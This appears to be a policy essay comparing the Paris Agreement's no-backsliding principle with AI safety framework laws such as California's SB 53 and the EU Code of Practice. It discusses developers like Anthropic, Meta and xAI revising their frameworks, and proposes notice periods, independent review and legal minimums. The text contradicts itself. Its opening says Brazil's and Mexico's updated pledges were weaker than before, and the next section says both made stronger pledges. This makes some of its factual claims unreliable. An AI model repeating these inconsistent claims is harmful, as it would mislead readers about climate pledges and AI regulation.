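Countries' newest pledges set targets for 2035. Rajamani reports that the UN's latest summary covered 64 of them, and that 88% of those countries said the global stocktake had informed their pledge, while 80% explained how. These figures reflect governments' own accounts, so they don't show how many countries strengthened, maintained or weakened their pledges. *Nationally Determined Contributions* (2025) reports that the UN's 2022 summary covered 193 parties' pledges, 142 of them new or updated. An updated pledge can be weaker than the one it replaces,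 as Brazil's and Mexico's were.

A new target year makes it harder to judge whether a pledge is stronger. Suppose a country emitted 150 million tonnes in 2020 and promised 100 million by 2030, a cut of 5 million a year. It then promises 90 million by 2035, a cut of 2 million a year. The new target is lower, so the country can call it a progression, but its emissions would fall less than half as fast. The court's opinion doesn't settle whether that is enough. The requirement of "highest possible ambition" might, and Benoit Mayer, a legal scholar, argues that courts could in some circumstances use it as a real standard. Jennifer Bansard, who leads the team behind the *Earth Negotiations Bulletin*, notes that assessing pledges would require a practical way to divide responsibility between rich and poor countries, which governments don't yet have.

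Brazil and Mexico made stronger pledges in this round. Brazil's 2035 range is below its original 2030 target. Mexico promised a fixed level of emissions instead of a cut from a forecast. Climate Action Tracker estimates that level at 506 to 592 million tonnes, excluding forests and land use, which is well below any of Mexico's earlier targets. Both countries had changed governments since 2020, which probably explains the stronger pledges better than Article 4.3 does. If the rule helped, it was most likely by making the 2020 pledges embarrassing, though it couldn't prevent them.

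### What the AI laws have and lack

| | Paris Agreement | California, SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Each pledge "will represent a progression" | None | None, but frameworks must stay "at least state-of-the-art" |
| Benchmark | The current pledge, the country's "highest possible ambition" and the 1.5°C goal | None for content | The best current practice in the industry |
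| Explanation | How the country has addressed progression | Why the developer made a material change | How and why the signatory made any change |
| Reviewer | None who may judge a pledge's content, except courts in some countries | The Attorney General, on compliance | The AI Office, which receives every version |
| Penalty for weakening | None | None | None directly, but possible fines under the AI Act |

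Under the Paris Agreement, a government has to explain how its pledge goes further than its last one, even if the explanation is unconvincing. A developer in California can give a reason for changing its framework without saying whether the change made it stronger or weaker. Lawmakers could fix this without banning any changes, by requiring developers to explain in every justification how the new framework compares with the old one. This would fit with Zhu's proposal that developers list each material change and its direction.

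The AI laws have stronger enforcement than the Paris Agreement. The Attorney General can seek a penalty from a developer that breaks its framework, but no one can fine Brazil for missing its target. The EU's AI Office can read a developer's old and new texts together and take their content into account, which the UN's reviewers are not allowed to do.

The largest gap is that safety frameworks have no shared benchmark. Climate pledges share a unit and a goal, so an outside group can convert Brazil's percentage into tonnes and compare it with a path to 1.5°C. Nobody can add up the risk that twelve developers accept and compare the total with a limit that governments have agreed on. The EU's "state-of-the-art" standard partly fills this gap, but it falls if the whole industry loosens its frameworks together, whereas the 1.5°C goal stays the same when countries weaken their pledges.

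### Keeping the number and moving the baseline

Developers have also kept a familiar term or number while changing what it means. In July 2026, Anthropic kept the word "double" in its threshold for automated AI research but added a second, faster pace that progress must also double. If that pace was 40% faster than the average, the change raised the baseline by 40%, much as Brazil kept its 43% emissions target but raised the baseline by a third.

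Anthropic was more open than Brazil, since it published a redline and gave its reasons. It also raised a threshold that its models may not be near, whereas Brazil changed a target for a fixed date. But the remedy is similar. Brazil should have restated its old target as a 57% cut from the new baseline. A developer that redefines a threshold or a safeguard level could be required to report how its latest models and protections rate under both definitions.

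A comparison with the old standard would have been most useful when Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard just before announcing that it had met the standard, because readers would have known whether the company also met the old version. The comparison would have taken little extra work because Anthropic already had to assess its security. Comparisons would be harder after a complete rewrite, and a developer could reasonably stop reporting the old result after a year or two. But requiring comparisons doesn't restrict what a developer may change, so it avoids most of the objections to a ban on weakening.

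### Should the law forbid weaker frameworks?

A no-backsliding rule would bar developers from replacing a safety framework with a weaker one. Its main advantage is that it would give critics and courts a standard for judging revisions. At present, an Attorney General who thinks a revision is reckless can challenge only how the developer disclosed it. Under the rule, Meta would have had to defend replacing "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations", and xAI would have had to defend removing its limit on dishonesty.

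The law could also put the burden of proof on the developer. Greenpeace lost in Mexico because it had to prove that the pledge was weaker. Outsiders know much less about a developer's safeguards than about a country's emissions, so they would rarely be able to prove that a framework had been weakened. A developer that had to show its new text was at least as strong as the old one would have a reason to write clearly.

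The rule would also still apply when competitors loosened their frameworks, unlike a standard based on industry practice. If it covered every large developer, none could gain an advantage by weakening its framework first.

However, developers would start from different places. Under a no-backsliding rule, Anthropic could never drop below the 34% that Stelling and colleagues gave its framework, while Cohere could stay at 8% forever. The rule would penalize the developers that voluntarily promised the most. It would also strengthen Anthropic's argument that the least careful companies would set the pace, because Anthropic would be legally unable to respond. The Paris Agreement reduces this problem because each country's pledge is also meant to reflect its highest possible ambition, though no official body checks whether it does.

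A strict rule would also preserve mistakes. Cutting emissions further is nearly always better for the climate, but testing a model more often isn't always better for safety. Such a rule might have forced Anthropic to keep the three-month limit that it blamed for rushed tests. Lawyers might also have advised the company against revising its framework to clarify an ambiguous threshold for AI research, since Zhu classed most of the changes in that revision as weakenings.

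Judging each promise separately freezes too much, so lawmakers could instead judge the framework as a whole and allow any revision whose improvements outweigh its weakenings. But Meta would probably have passed that test, because its 2026 revision added and strengthened far more commitments than it cut back. Under it, a company could delete its most important promise and make up for it with a dozen minor ones. Climate pledges mostly avoid both problems because their main promise can be expressed as one number.

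One objection to banning weaker pledges, which persuaded some of the Paris negotiators, is that countries would promise less if they could never back out of a promise. It isn't clear that the negotiators were right, because nobody tried the ban. But AI developers already write more vaguely where a promise is enforceable, and making every promise permanent would give them even more reason to use noncommittal words like "may".

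The leading developers published their first frameworks years ago, but they are still adding commitments in areas such as manipulation and loss of control, where the science is young. A strict rule against weakening commitments would give them reason to add fewer. A company might also loosen its framework just before the rule took effect, so lawmakers would have to compare later versions with the text in force when they introduced the bill.

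A ban on weakening the legal framework would also encourage OpenAI and Anthropic to put every new promise in their voluntary policies instead, where they could withdraw it freely. To prevent this, the law would have to cover all of a company's published safety commitments, but companies might then stop publishing the voluntary ones.

The negotiators' worry that countries would leave applies more to the EU than to California, because a signatory that disliked a no-backsliding rule could leave the Code of Practice and show compliance with the AI Act some other way, while a large developer can't opt out of SB 53 so easily.

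These objections are strong enough to rule out a general ban on weakening promises, but they are weaker for a few promises where doing more is rarely harmful and compliance is easy to check. Promises to publish test results, keep old versions online or give outside reviewers access are good candidates for a narrower ban. A developer could still make such a promise more specific or replace it with a stricter one, but it could not disclose less.

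### Notice, review and a minimum

For other promises, milder rules could keep some of the benefits of a ban on weakening them. The simplest would be for California to require developers to publish a material change 30 days before it takes effect, rather than within 30 days after making it. Corrections and changes that only strengthen a framework could take effect immediately.

Under a 30-day notice rule, Anthropic's old ASL-3 standard would have applied until 13 June 2025, so the company would have had to meet it, delay Claude Opus 4 by about three weeks, or openly break its policy. The rule would also settle which version of a framework binds a developer after a change, a question that SB 53 leaves open.

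Requiring a month's notice would have done less to protect Anthropic's promise to pause. Critics and employees would have had a month to object, but the company had been considering the change for a long time and would probably have gone ahead. The main risk is that developers would label weakenings as corrections. Lawmakers could penalize developers who do so unreasonably. An exception for genuine emergencies would need to require a written explanation afterwards.

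Independent review would address the problem of evidence. A reviewer with access to the unredacted documents would publish a judgment on whether a change weakens the framework and whether the developer's reasons support it. The developer could still go ahead with the change. Governments deliberately denied the UN's reviewers this role under the Paris Agreement, so unofficial groups showed what Brazil had done. They could do so because countries publish emissions inventories. A comparable group studying AI developers has to work from the developers' own descriptions of their safeguards.

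Illinois could give this job to the auditors its law already requires. The three models Zhu used closely matched his own classifications of the direction of changes, which suggests that reviewers could be fairly consistent about direction. Judging the reasons for changes would be harder. For example, a reviewer might accept that a single company can't achieve the highest level of security and still think Anthropic should have kept a stronger minimum for its chemical and biological threshold. A lenient reviewer could also make a bad change look respectable, so the reviewer's independence would matter as much as its expertise.

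A legal minimum would hold every large developer to the same standards and let each one weaken any commitments that go beyond them. This would remove the unfairness to early movers, because companies that had promised more could weaken their frameworks to the minimum, and companies that had promised less would have to strengthen theirs. The minimum standards proposed in New York would work roughly this way. The standards would be difficult to choose, because a requirement for "adequate safeguards" would let developers decide what is adequate, while a detailed list could be out of date within a year.

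A legal minimum for safeguards can also lead companies to weaken theirs. Microsoft cited its regulatory obligations when it halved the frequency of its reviews. Some developers would probably treat a minimum as the target. If the law also required notice and review, a company that weakened its safeguards to the minimum would at least have to announce the change beforehand and hear an outsider's opinion of its reasons.
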